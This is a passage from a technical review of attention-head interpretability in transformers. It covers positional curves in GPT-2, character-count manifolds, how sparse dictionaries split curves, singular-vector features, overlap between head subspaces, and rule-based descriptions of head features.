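Each later head reads the residual stream through its own matrices, so angles in the stream don't determine what that head can distinguish. For example, Luger and colleagues' answer-selection head had similar keys for features that were almost perpendicular in the stream. A claim that a later head treats two writes alike therefore requires comparing them after that head's query, key or value matrix has been applied.

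### A head output is an average

An attention head's weights are positive and sum to one, whereas each feature's activation in a sparse autoencoder can grow without limit, independently of the others. The head's output therefore always lies in the convex hull of the value vectors, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. With two source tokens this region is a line segment, and with three it is usually a triangle. Fel and colleagues prove that the rest of the attention layer preserves this structure. The output matrix moves the corners of the region but keeps the weights, and adding up the heads gives a Minkowski sum, the set of all points formed by adding one point from each head's region.

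If a head raises its attention to "If" from 0.5 to 0.8, it has to take 0.3 away from other tokens. Its output moves towards the corner for "If" and away from others. An autoencoder can describe this with one feature that grows and others that shrink, but its design doesn't force the gains and losses to balance. If researchers amplify a feature past a certain strength, the edited output leaves the region, and the head could not have produced it from that prompt with any attention pattern.

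The two descriptions nearly agree in one common case. Inactive heads often attend to the first token of a text, and if that token's value vector is close to zero, so is one corner of the region. Shifting attention from the first token to another then moves the output along a roughly fixed direction, up to a maximum.

The convex-hull result is exact, but it is weak because it holds for every head, even an untrained one, and the region changes with every prompt. Across a large body of text, the regions could together fill all 64 dimensions. So the result doesn't show that a head's concepts are regions rather than directions.

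Fel and colleagues propose that stronger claim separately, as the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a token's vector is a sum of a few mixtures, each from a fixed set of landmarks. One mixture might place the token near "rabbit" among animals, another near "brown" among colours. In DINOv2's last layer, ten landmarks per image reconstructed the tokens with less error than the sparse autoencoder did. But it is easier to fit landmarks to one image than to fit a dictionary to all images. Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and note that other kinds of geometry could produce the same results.

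If the hypothesis is right, it supports keeping the heads' outputs separate, because a Minkowski sum can usually be decomposed in more than one way. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles and also the sum of three line segments. Someone who saw only a layer's summed output couldn't tell whether it came from two heads with triangular output regions or three whose regions are line segments. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier activations to recover the parts.

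### Position as a curve

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, found heads in GPT-2 small whose writes follow a curve. They predicted what each head writes for each current token from the head's average attention to each type of token. Five of the seven heads that departed most from this prediction write positional information, four in layer 1 (1.2, 1.3, 1.8 and 1.10) and one in layer 2 (2.7).

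Adler and colleagues subtracted the current token's average from what each head writes after the output matrix. A smooth function of the token's position explained 90 to 99 percent of the remaining variance. Two dimensions contained 97 to 98 percent of this positional part.

Within those two dimensions, the writes trace a smooth curve as position increases. In the three heads that attend mainly to the first token (1.3, 1.8 and 2.7), the coefficient on the main axis changes steadily from one sign to the other, while the coefficient on the second axis follows an arc. The positional part is shortest near the middle of the passage, where the main coefficient passes through zero, so its length is a poor guide to position. A single feature whose activation can't be negative could follow the main coefficient only on one side of zero.

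These three heads also write something that isn't stored at the token they attend to. The first token's value vector is the same wherever the head attends from, but the amount of attention it receives varies, and the current token's position predicts that amount with an $R^2$ between 0.91 and 0.996. As the position changes, the output moves towards or away from a fixed corner of the convex hull. The rest of the variation comes from the attention left over for nearby tokens, which also shifts with position. The paper's main text describes these heads as moving the first token's position, but its appendix more convincingly describes them as writing the current token's position.

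The heads do more than amplify the position vector that GPT-2 adds to each token's embedding. Only 0.2 to 19 percent of the variance in their positional writes lies in the ten dimensions that hold nearly all of the original signal. To test whether the model uses the new version, Adler and colleagues found the 20 dimensions that best captured the five heads' combined positional writes and deleted that part of the heads' outputs, leaving the original position vector in the residual stream unchanged.

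| What they removed | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| The 20 dimensions, from the five position heads | 0.0117 |
| The same 20 dimensions, from other layer 1 heads | 0.0003 |
| 20 random dimensions | 0.0011 |

The loss rose most on tokens inside numbers (0.028) and hardly at all on punctuation (0.002). This is good evidence that later layers use what the five heads write about position, although the average effect is small. But both controls are weak because they remove very little of what the heads write. A stricter control would remove other content with the same variance. The experiment also doesn't test whether the curved shape matters, because deleting the subspace would raise the loss just as much if the positions were arranged in some other way.

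This result may also be specific to models like GPT-2. Models with rotary position embeddings, such as Gemma 2, put position information into the queries and keys and keep absolute position out of the value vectors.

### A count built by many heads

Sometimes several heads build a curve together. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track the number of characters since the last line break. The researchers averaged the residual vectors after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95 percent of their variance.

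The curve would be easy to mistake for a straight line, because a linear regression on the residual stream predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. A linear regression can also predict a number from its position on a curve, provided the curve keeps rising in one direction, much as height alone shows how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses these six dimensions. When they replaced a token's average position on the curve with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line. Removing the six dimensions greatly affected the loss only when the next token was a line break.

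They attribute the curvature to many attention heads, each contributing a piece, because a single component's output doesn't vary enough to create the whole curve. A dictionary for one of these heads would therefore describe only that head's piece.

Other heads then use the shape to detect the end of the line. Their QK matrices rotate the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that the curves match best when the count and the width differ by a certain number of characters. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space left. This is evidence that a model uses the arrangement of the points as well as the subspace they lie in, and it is better evidence than the ablation in GPT-2.

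### What a sparse dictionary does to a curve

Gurnee and colleagues' dictionary, a crosscoder, represents the character count with ten features. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen at higher counts. Usually two or three are active at a time. Their weighted sums follow the curve closely, apart from slight kinks near the feature directions.

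A circle shows why a dictionary produces such families. Suppose a head writes points on a circle of radius one, and the dictionary's features are evenly spaced around it. If only one feature can be active, each point gets the nearest feature and the dictionary misses the rest. If two can be active, the two neighbours reconstruct the point exactly. For features that are an angle $\Delta$ apart, a point at an angle $\theta$ from the first needs the activations

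$$f_1 = \frac{\sin(\Delta-\theta)}{\sin\Delta}, \qquad f_2 = \frac{\sin\theta}{\sin\Delta} .$$

The L1 penalty depends on the sum of the two, which is largest halfway between the features.

| Features on the circle | Cosine of neighbours | Variance missed with one active | Largest sum with two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 18.2% | 1.41 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 8.7% | 1.15 |
| 12 | 0.87 | 2.3% | 1.04 |
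| 24 | 0.97 | 0.6% | 1.01 |

Adding features always improves the result, whether training limits the number of active features or penalizes their activations. The same circle could therefore produce four features in one dictionary and 24 in another, and neither number measures how many things the head writes.

Each feature in such a family can have an accurate label, such as "between 35 and 55 characters", and ten labels of this kind cover the whole range. But the labels don't show that the features have an order or that the model is representing a single quantity. One can still recognise the family, because each feature is similar to the next and the ranges where they are active overlap. With only 64 dimensions, though, cosines must be well above the chance level of about 0.12 to be evidence of this similarity.

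Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces a "complexity tax" on the explanation, but they don't recommend giving up dictionaries. They first tried to study line breaking without looking at features and made little progress, partly because they were searching for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They learned what to look for by examining the features. Researchers can describe a curve directly only when they already know which quantity varies along it.

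Other summary measures can also fail to reveal a curve. Effective rank counts dimensions, so a curve and a shapeless cloud can get the same score. The line-width head's three behaviours formed separate clusters, so not all content forms curves.

### Singular vectors as features

Two perpendicular axes describe a curve in a plane more briefly than a dozen features do. Such axes are available for any head without training a dictionary, from the singular value decomposition of its weights:

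$$W_O W_V = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\, p_k q_k^\top .$$

In the OV matrix on the left, each term reads the source token along $v_k$ (a right singular vector) and writes along $u_k$ (a left singular vector), with strength $\sigma_k$. In the QK matrix on the right, each term compares the current token along $p_k$ with the source token along $q_k$. The $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $v_k$, the $p_k$ and the $q_k$. Changing $z$ to $Rz$ doesn't change the OV product, so the angles between the $u_k$ are angles between the directions the head writes along.

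Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when a head's singular vectors match a model's features, but only for the QK matrix. They added an attention head to the toy model from *Toy Models of Superposition* and trained it to attend when one feature was present in the current token and another in the source token. After training, the head had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along the two features. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to recognise 20 pairs of features, and all 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular vectors.

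The match depends on how the features are arranged. For a single pair, Franco and colleagues prove that the singular vector on the query side is proportional to

$$\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad \Sigma_X = X X^\top ,$$

where $x_1$ is the feature the head looks for and the columns of $X$ are all the features that can occur in the query token. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, this vector points exactly along $x_1$. Otherwise it is tilted away from $x_1$ to reduce interference from the other features. For several features to match at once, they must also be nearly perpendicular, because singular vectors are. In the toy model, training moved the features the head needed into such an arrangement.

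Nobody can observe the true features in GPT-2 and Pythia, so the team tested whether a few terms of the QK sum account for an attention score, as the match implies. They report that they do. This supports the match only indirectly, since a few terms could also dominate simply because their singular values are much larger than the rest.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* uses the singular vectors of each head's QK and OV matrices to study ten language models. It treats a head as a channel that passes information from one token to another when the two match on a pair of QK directions and the source token also has a component along an OV direction. More informative words, such as "Newton" compared with "he", tend to have larger components along these OV directions. The paper measures how informative a word is by how far it shifts a model's answers to a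 set of questions.

The OV directions in this analysis are the right singular vectors, $v_k$, so the result is about what a head reads from the source token. It supports the idea that a head copies more from some words than from others, but it doesn't show that the corresponding write directions, $u_k$, have separate meanings. The QK result of Franco and colleagues concerns where a head attends, so it doesn't show this either.

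Even if some $u_k$ have clear meanings, they can't replace an overcomplete dictionary. A head has at most 64 of them, or 128 if both signs count as separate features. They can reconstruct every write exactly, but usually only by combining many directions. Suppose a head writes three unrelated things along directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. A dictionary can give each one its own feature, but two perpendicular axes can match at most one of the three, and each of the others becomes a mixture of both axes (−0.5 of one and ±0.87 of the other). With 1,024 things to write, almost all would be mixtures. The weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues avoids this limit because its parts don't have to be perpendicular.

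Singular vectors are also computed without using the text the model processes. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of the two vectors within their plane is an equally valid decomposition, and the weights can't show which rotation is meaningful. Only the activations can show which combinations the head writes. For a head like 1.2, whose positional writes lie almost entirely in a plane, perpendicular axes could define the plane and a dictionary could show which parts of it the head uses.

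## Whether different heads write the same content

GPT-2 small has five heads that write information about position, several induction heads, and several heads that copy names. If such heads write the same content, separate dictionaries describe it repeatedly. But "the same content" could mean that two heads write to the same subspace, that they write along the same feature directions, or that the same information can be read from either head's output. Evidence for one of these claims may have little bearing on the other two.

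### Three claims that can come apart

Imagine a residual stream with four dimensions, where each head writes to two of them. Head A writes $(p, q, 0, 0)$, where $p$ is 1 if the source word is plural and $q$ is 1 if it has a capital letter. Let $r$ and $s$ represent two unrelated facts, such as whether the word is in quotation marks and whether it is in a list. The table compares head A with three possible versions of head B.

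| Head B writes | Same subspace | Shared feature direction | Same information |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.71\,(r+s,\; r-s,\; 0,\; 0)$ | yes | no | no |
| $(r, 0, s, 0)$ | no | yes | no |
| $(0, 0, p, q)$ | no | no | yes |

In the first row, both heads write to the same plane, but head B's directions are 45 degrees away from head A's. In the second, the heads share one direction but use it for different facts, so a later head that reads only the first coordinate can't distinguish a plural from a quotation. In the third, deleting head A's output would leave both facts readable from head B.

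If features from two heads point the same way and are active on the same tokens, the heads share that information. Two heads can have many matching features only if their subspaces overlap.

### Matching the features of two heads

Suppose researchers have fitted a dictionary of 1,024 features to the $z$ of each head. The two sets of directions are in different coordinates, so the first step is to map both into the residual stream and rescale them to length one:

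$$\hat a_k = \frac{W_O^A a_k}{\lVert W_O^A a_k \rVert}, \qquad \hat b_l = \frac{W_O^B b_l}{\lVert W_O^B b_l \rVert}, \qquad c_{kl} = \hat a_k^\top \hat b_l .$$

For each feature of head A, the candidate match is the feature of head B with the largest cosine $c_{kl}$. The sign of the cosine matters because two features with a cosine of −1 cancel when both are active. The next step is to run the same text through both heads and correlate the activations of the matched features across tokens.

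A pair with a high cosine and a high correlation is fully the same feature. If only the cosine is high, the heads write the same thing on different occasions. Heads 5.1 and 5.5, the two induction heads that need matches of different lengths, may be an example. If only the correlation is high, the heads may be writing the same fact in different directions, or two facts that usually occur together. A search for high cosines would miss such pairs, so researchers should also search for the best match by correlation.

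Both numbers should be compared with the cosines expected by chance. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine of zero on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. The largest of 1,024 random cosines is on average about 3.25 standard deviations above zero, or 0.12. A typical feature therefore has a match this good in a completely unrelated dictionary, although a cosine of 0.12 would be surprising for a pair chosen in advance. The largest cosine among the roughly one million pairs of features would be about 0.18.

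This baseline is too low if the heads' write subspaces overlap. If both heads write to the same 64 dimensions, their features are as crowded as those within one head's dictionary, and the best of 1,024 random cosines is about 0.40. A better baseline comes from applying the same random rotation to all of head B's features within its write subspace, rerunning the search, and repeating this many times with new rotations. This preserves the overlap between the subspaces and the angles among head B's features, and removes only the correspondence with head A.

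To estimate how high the correlations would be by chance, one can shift head B's activations along the text by a few hundred tokens. Each feature is then active as often as before, but no longer at the same places as its partner. One must repeat the search for the best match on the shifted data, because choosing the best of 1,024 candidates also inflates correlations.

The procedure also needs an upper limit, because two dictionaries trained on the same head from different random starts won't match perfectly. If only 60 percent of their features match, then a 45 percent match between two different heads is three quarters of the highest rate one could expect.

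Dictionaries can also divide the same content differently. Suppose head A has one feature for all months, and head B has twelve perpendicular features, one for each month, whose sum points in the same direction as head A's feature. Each of the twelve has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.29, with head A's feature and is active on about a twelfth of the tokens where that feature is active. The heads would look dissimilar if their features were matched one-to-one, so it helps to check whether a small group of head B's features together reproduces a feature of head A.

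### How far write subspaces overlap

Researchers can measure the overlap between subspaces from the weights alone. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, find the closest pair of directions in two subspaces, then the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on. The projection kernel adds up the squared cosines of the 64 angles:

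$$\mathrm{PK}(A,B) = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i = \operatorname{tr}(P_A P_B),$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the projections onto the two subspaces. It is 64 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. If they have exactly ten dimensions in common and are otherwise perpendicular, it is 10.

Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's residual stream have an average projection kernel of $64^2/768$, or 5.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the query matrices of every pair of heads, then the key, value and output matrices. The average over all these comparisons was 7.65, which is far outside the range for random subspaces but only 12 percent of the maximum, compared with 8.3 percent by chance. This average combines all four kinds of matrix, so the average for outputs alone may differ somewhat.

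Overlap between the outputs of heads in the same layer declined with depth, while overlap between their queries and between their keys grew. The write subspaces of the previous-token heads that Bushnaq and colleagues studied also overlapped little.

The projection kernel limits how many perpendicular features two heads can share. When perpendicular unit vectors in head A's subspace are projected onto head B's subspace, their squared lengths add up to at most $\mathrm{PK}(A,B)$. A vector with a match in head B at a cosine of 0.8 or more contributes at least $0.8^2 = 0.64$ to that sum. Two heads with a projection kernel of 7.65 can therefore share at most 11 perpendicular features at that threshold. An overcomplete dictionary could fit more than 11 features into the shared directions, but they could not all be perpendicular to one another.

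How the overlap is distributed across the 64 angles matters as much as its total. If a projection kernel of 7.65 were divided evenly among them, each cosine would be 0.35 and no feature could have a match at 0.8. Between two random subspaces of this size, even the closest pair of directions has a cosine of only about 0.55. Matches above that level therefore can't come from chance overlap between the subspaces, however large the dictionaries are.

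The measure weights all 64 dimensions equally, although a head may do most of its writing in a few. Two heads could share 60 dimensions that they hardly use and be perpendicular in the four that contain most of what they write. Because the cosines are squared, the measure also doesn't distinguish a head that writes a name from one that writes its negative.

### Heads with the same role

Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested whether heads with the same role have more similar weights. They labelled 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads with the roles known from the indirect-object task, adding some previous-token and induction heads based on their attention on repeated random tokens. The table shows the AUC, which here is the probability that a pair of heads with the same role has a higher projection kernel than a pair without a shared role. Guessing would give 0.5.

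| Role | Pairs | Queries | Keys | Values | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Previous token | 45 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Induction | 15 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Name mover | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Negative name mover | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Backup name mover | 28 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| S-inhibition | 6 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

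Induction heads and the ordinary and backup name movers resemble one another more in their queries and keys than in their outputs. Previous-token heads are the clearest exception. The scores average about 0.85 for queries and keys and 0.75 for outputs. Several rows are based on very few pairs. Heads with the same role also tend to be in nearby layers, and heads in the same layer usually overlap more than average, so some of the similarity may come from depth rather than role.

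Most surprisingly, the write subspaces of the backup name movers overlap less than those of most other pairs of heads, even though these heads all copy names into the prediction. This is possible because different vectors can raise the score of the same name. Suppose two heads each write a vector that has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction that raises the score of "Mary". Both raise the score, but the cosine between the two vectors can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Later layers could read the same name from either head, even if a dictionary lists two different features.

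The ordinary name movers' output matrices are the most similar of any role by another measure in the same study, Procrustes similarity, with an AUC of 1.00. But that measure allows any rotation of the residual stream before comparing two matrices, so it shows that the matrices have a similar shape, not that the heads write in the same directions.

The words closest to a head's write subspace give some evidence of specialisation. They are mostly personal pronouns for head 9.4, punctuation marks such as "?" and "!" for head 8.5, and often political words for head 10.6. But when Yamagiwa and colleagues checked which words the heads promote on ordinary web text, they found no meaningful pattern. A subspace shows what a head could write, which may be much more than it usually writes.

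### Shared readers are not shared writes

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how closely the directions that one component writes to match those that a later component reads from. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the study of effective rank.) If $W$ is the writer's matrix and $R$ the reader's, the coupling coefficient $C$ satisfies

$$C^2 = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F^2}{\lVert R\rVert_F^2\,\lVert W\rVert_F^2} = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl} .$$

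Here $q_l$ is the share of the writer's total squared strength in its $l$-th output direction, $p_k$ is the corresponding share for the reader's $k$-th input direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between these two directions. Unlike the projection kernel, this measure gives more weight to directions in which the matrices are strong.

A high coupling shows that one head can read what another writes, but two heads read by the same later head may write different content. Suppose a later head reads two perpendicular directions equally, and two earlier heads each write along a different one. Each earlier head then has a $C^2$ of 0.5 with the later head, but their writes don't overlap. The same formula could compare what two heads write, with $p$ and $q$ as the shares of each head's write variance along each direction on real text. This would also account for how much a head uses each dimension,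 which the projection kernel leaves out.

Wang used two null distributions, which gave very different results. The first keeps the strengths in each matrix and gives the two subspaces a random orientation, for which the average $C^2$ is exactly 1/768. Against this baseline, 47 percent of GPT-2 small's connections between heads were at least two standard deviations above chance, compared with 2 to 3 percent in untrained models. Wang built the second from the trained model itself, comparing each connection with the median for connections of the same type that span the same number of layers. After an allowance for false discoveries, 1,051 of 28,512 connections, or 3.7 percent, stood out against this baseline.

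Matching features would raise the same problem. Trained heads read the same embeddings and contribute to the same predictions, so many pairs may match better than random directions without being especially alike. To claim that two heads write the same content, researchers should also show that they match better than a typical pair of heads the same distance apart.

The map offers evidence that some heads work in groups. A standard community-detection algorithm divided GPT-2 small's heads into five groups, and one group of 30 heads contained all five induction heads that Wang had identified by their behaviour. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7 percent of the model's ability to copy repeated random tokens, compared with a median of 1.9 percent for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8 percent.

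Wang concludes that the other 25 heads, which have little effect when ablated one at a time, contain redundant machinery. Redundant heads may write the same features as the induction heads, or something different that leads to the same prediction, as the backup name movers seem to. Comparing the heads' dictionaries could distinguish these explanations, which the ablation can't do.

Another experiment suggests that overlap between heads may be concentrated in a few directions. Wang pooled the matrices that all heads use to read and write, together with the embeddings, and found the ten directions with the highest total coupling. Deleting the two most closely tied to position from the residual stream of GPT-2 small removed 92.3 percent of its copying ability, compared with 0.2 percent for two random directions. The deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats per token, so the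 two directions serve more than copying. Because the method pools reading and writing, it doesn't show how many heads write to these directions.

### Reading the same information from every head

Image models provide the most direct test of whether different heads carry the same information. Shkolnikov (2026) trained a separate linear probe on the output of each of the 16 heads in one layer of DINOv2 to predict how far each finger was bent in photographs of hands. The probes were trained on 6,400 images and tested on another 1,600. They were about equally accurate for every head, with an $R^2$ between 0.40 and 0.48. No head seemed to specialise in a particular joint, but this second check was based on how widely each head spread its attention, not on what it wrote.

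Similar scores don't prove that the heads supply the same information, since each could predict a different part of the variation. If two heads with an $R^2$ of 0.44 made independent errors, combining them would give about

$$\frac{2s}{1+2s} = 0.61, \qquad s = \frac{0.44}{1-0.44} = 0.79,$$

and all 16 together would reach 0.93. A probe on the layer's full representation reached only 0.52. This suggests that the heads make many of the same errors and so carry largely the same information about fingers. The comparison is rough, because that representation is the residual stream and not the joined head outputs. Probing two heads together would be a better test.

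The result is even weaker evidence about features. Shkolnikov also compared whole models and found that two could predict finger angles equally well from dissimilar representations. Across 28 pairs of models, the similarity of their representations was almost uncorrelated with the difference in their accuracy (0.03). This may be because the target has only five numbers, which many different sets of directions can predict. The same applies to heads. They all read from a residual stream in which finger positions are already available, and a random 64-dimensional projection of that stream might predict the angles nearly as well. Without such a control, one can't tell whether training gave the heads a common function or whether they carry the information only because it was available in the stream.

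Heads can also be compared by their effect on the model's answer. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each hidden unit raises or lowers the score of the model's top prediction, then fits a sparse autoencoder to these contributions instead of to the activations. Each dictionary entry, called a mode, is a set of units that act together on the output. In the attention layers of ViT-B, an image classifier, contributions were sparser than activations. Changing the units in a mode also controlled the predictions better than changing units chosen from activations, although ablations worked less well than in convolutional networks.

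These modes could show whether heads act separately or together, provided the analysis is done before the output matrix, where each unit belongs to one head. ViT-B has 12 heads of 64 units, so one could add up each mode's weight within each head. Even a mode spread at random over the layer would have slightly more weight in some heads than in others, so the right comparison is with the same 768 units divided into 12 random groups of 64. If modes were hardly more concentrated in real heads than in random groups, dividing the layer into heads would be a poor way to describe effects on the output. It could still be a good way to describe content, since a head that writes "Mary" and one that writes "not the second name" can have the same effect on the answer.

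### Which dictionary suits which result

For heads in the same layer, the choice between separate dictionaries and a layer dictionary depends mainly on how often the heads' features are active together. A layer dictionary can combine two features that are active together, whatever their directions in the residual stream. If features in different heads are rarely active together, a layer dictionary has no advantage over separate ones.

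Cosines between heads' writes matter for a shared dictionary like the one O'Neill and Bui applied to each head, because it saves features only when several heads write in the same direction, perhaps on different tokens or in different layers. That content would then also have the same feature number in every head. If the heads write the same fact in different directions, a shared dictionary needs a separate entry for each direction.

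The weight subspaces of heads in GPT-2 small overlap only modestly, which is evidence against a shared dictionary for all its heads, though some pairs may overlap enough to benefit from one. The probes in DINOv2 support using a layer dictionary for properties such as finger position, which separate dictionaries might list 16 times. Separate dictionaries have little disadvantage for content that only a few heads write, such as the country names that Basile and colleagues located with Head Pursuit. One model may well contain both kinds of content. None of these studies directly matched the features of two heads, and Wang leaves a map between dictionary features to future work.

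Many recent language models, unlike GPT-2, use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share key and value matrices but have different query and output matrices. Yamagiwa and colleagues mention this as a complication for their method, but it makes sharing a dictionary easier. The $z$ vectors of these heads are averages of the same value vectors, so they have the same coordinates. One dictionary fitted to $z$ could serve the whole group, and a feature would mean the same thing for every head in it. Each head's output matrix can still write that feature in a different direction in the residual stream.

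## Whether a feature's description says what the head wrote

A dictionary shared by several heads would give a feature the same label in each head, even if the heads write it in different directions. The label could still be right, because researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages where it is most active. Those passages show when the feature is active, which is only indirectly related to what the head adds to the residual stream.

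### Four things a label can describe

A label can describe the contexts in which a feature is active, the token the head attends to, the direction the head writes, or how later layers use what the head writes. These can differ even for a simple feature. In the dictionary that Friedman and colleagues fitted to the first head of GPT-2 small, one feature is most active at "then" in sentences such as "If a funeral home is not moving the body, then". A reader would probably label it "then, in a conditional".

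That label describes the context correctly, but direct feature attribution traces the activation to "If". The current token, "then", affects how much the head writes about "If" but adds no content of its own. The head's weights also make "you" attend to "If", with a score of 0.088 compared with 0.132 for "then", so at "you" the head would write the same content more weakly. "An 'If' came earlier" therefore describes the write better.

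Nobody has shown what later layers do with this. An MLP might combine it with "then", which is already in the residual stream at that position, or a later head might copy it to another token.

| What the label describes | For this feature | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Context | "then" after an earlier "If" | Predict its activity on new text |
| Token attended to | "If" | Split the activation by source token |
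| Direction written | Probably "an 'If' came earlier" | Map the feature's direction through $W_O$ |
| Later use | Unknown | Remove the feature and see what changes |

The context and the attended token explain what activates the feature through the encoder, while the direction and its later use concern what the feature contributes through the decoder.

### Content that the head inherits

A label can also give a head credit for work that earlier layers did. To see how, write the residual vector at each source token as a sum of features, with $f_k(x_j)$ as the activation of input feature $k$ at token $j$ and $d_k$ as its direction. Leaving out bias terms and whatever this sum misses, Friedman and colleagues express the activation of a head's feature with encoder row $w$ as

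$$\operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \sum_k f_k(x_j)\, s_k\Big), \qquad s_k = w^\top W_V\, d_k .$$

They call $s_k$ the value score. It measures how strongly input feature $k$ activates the head's feature when the head attends to it.

The activations $f_k(x_j)$ were already in the residual stream before the head ran. Suppose an MLP in layer 5 marks a phrase as sarcastic with an activation of 4, and a head in layer 10 attends to that phrase with a weight of 0.5. If the value score is 0.9, the head's feature has an activation of $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 1.8$. The head has only moved the result of the earlier computation, but the feature's strongest examples will all follow sarcastic phrases, so a reader may conclude that the head detects sarcasm.

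This matters less in the first layer, where a source token holds only its own embedding and position. In later layers, even knowing which token a head attends to can be misleading. In the HeadVis study, for example, one head attended to an unimportant "a" because an earlier head had stored information about Zambia there.

The head contributes the choice of source, which a label for the content leaves out. When a head copies "B" from the correct option of a multiple-choice question, the label "B" describes the write accurately but doesn't explain how the head selected that option.

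To test whether a head inherited a feature's content, researchers can first keep the attention weights fixed and replace the value vector at the source token with one from another prompt. If the head's feature disappears, its content came from the source. They can then look for a feature at the source that already has the same meaning. If one exists and the head's feature rises and falls with it, the head inherited the content.

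Tracing inherited content further back soon makes the description long. Friedman and colleagues point out that a rule for a later layer can contain rules from the layer below, which gives patterns over three or more tokens. In a model with MLP layers, a chain of such rules is incomplete without a description of what the MLPs do.

### Replacing labels with rules

Friedman and colleagues wanted to describe features with explicit rules taken from the model's weights instead of labels based on examples. They trained a dictionary of 2,048 features for each head on 2 billion tokens of web text, in passages of 64 tokens. The input features came from existing dictionaries for the residual stream, with 24,576 features each.

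The value score explains what happens once the head attends to a token. To explain the attention itself, they use a second score, $t_{qk} = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k$, which is the weight term in HeadVis's QK attributions. It pairs an input feature $q$ at the current token (the query feature) with an input feature $k$ at the source token (the key feature).

If $t_{qk}$ is high, a token where $q$ is active tends to attend to tokens where $k$ is active. If the value score of $k$ is also high, the two scores give a skip-gram rule that the head's feature should be active when $k$ occurs anywhere before $q$. For the "If" feature, the strongest rule pairs the key "If", which has a value score of 0.139, with the query "then".

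Some features take many rules to describe. One in the same head is active in various passages about cars. Its keys include "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck", and its queries include "sober", "cruise" and "seat". Its description lists key-query pairs, any of which can activate the feature.

An absence rule arises when a query attends strongly to a key whose value score is negative. This key draws attention away from other keys and suppresses the head's feature, so the feature is active only when the key is absent.

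A counting rule depends on how often something has occurred. One feature in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" has appeared several times. A head can count like this by dividing its attention between the word and the first token of the text. If the first token and each "games" have equal weight before scaling, one occurrence gets 1/2 of the attention, two get 2/3 and three get 3/4. A feature with a threshold of 0.6 would become active at the second occurrence. The paper gives only a few examples of counting rules and doesn't estimate how common they are.

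### How well the rules predict activity

There are about 600 million possible pairs of query and key features, so the team had to narrow the search. For each feature of a head, they took the 100 keys with the highest value scores, and for each key the 100 queries with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs in two ways. The first multiplies the value score by the attention score, which needs no data. The second uses gradients on a small set of examples to estimate how much each pair affects the feature's activation.

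Weights alone can suggest rules that never apply. The second key for the "If" feature is "Both", and two of its three strongest queries appear to be features for positions 69 and 81, although no training passage was longer than 64 tokens.

The researchers tested whether the rules could predict if a feature was active. For 100 features per head, they collected the passages where the feature was most active and an equal number of random passages where it was inactive (100 of each according to the main text, 150 according to the appendix). They held some passages back for testing. A rule list predicted activity if any of its pairs occurred in the right order. They measured precision, the share of predicted activations that were real, and recall, the share of real activations that the rules predicted.

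Skip-gram rules described the features fairly well, and longer lists of rules did better. Ranking the rules by gradients gave higher recall with fewer rules, but lower precision. According to the abstract, about 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well.

But the test is easier than it looks. Rule lists that never predicted any activity received a precision of 1, which makes very short lists look better than they are. Friedman and colleagues also acknowledge that their test favours recall over precision, because random inactive passages rarely resemble the active ones.

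Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive passages can also make a rule list look more precise than it would be on ordinary text. Suppose a list correctly flags 90 percent of active tokens and wrongly flags 2 percent of inactive ones. On a balanced test, its precision (the share of flagged tokens on which the feature is active) is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.02), or 98 percent. If the feature is active on only one token in a thousand in ordinary text, the list's precision there is about 4 percent.

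The rules fitted worse in later layers, even with more terms. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the input features may be part of the reason. The rules also use only one pair at a time, while attention can depend on several at once, as when "then" attends to "If" only if the two are close together. They are also based on the assumption that the same property of the source token attracts the head's attention and determines what it writes, which isn't true of every head.

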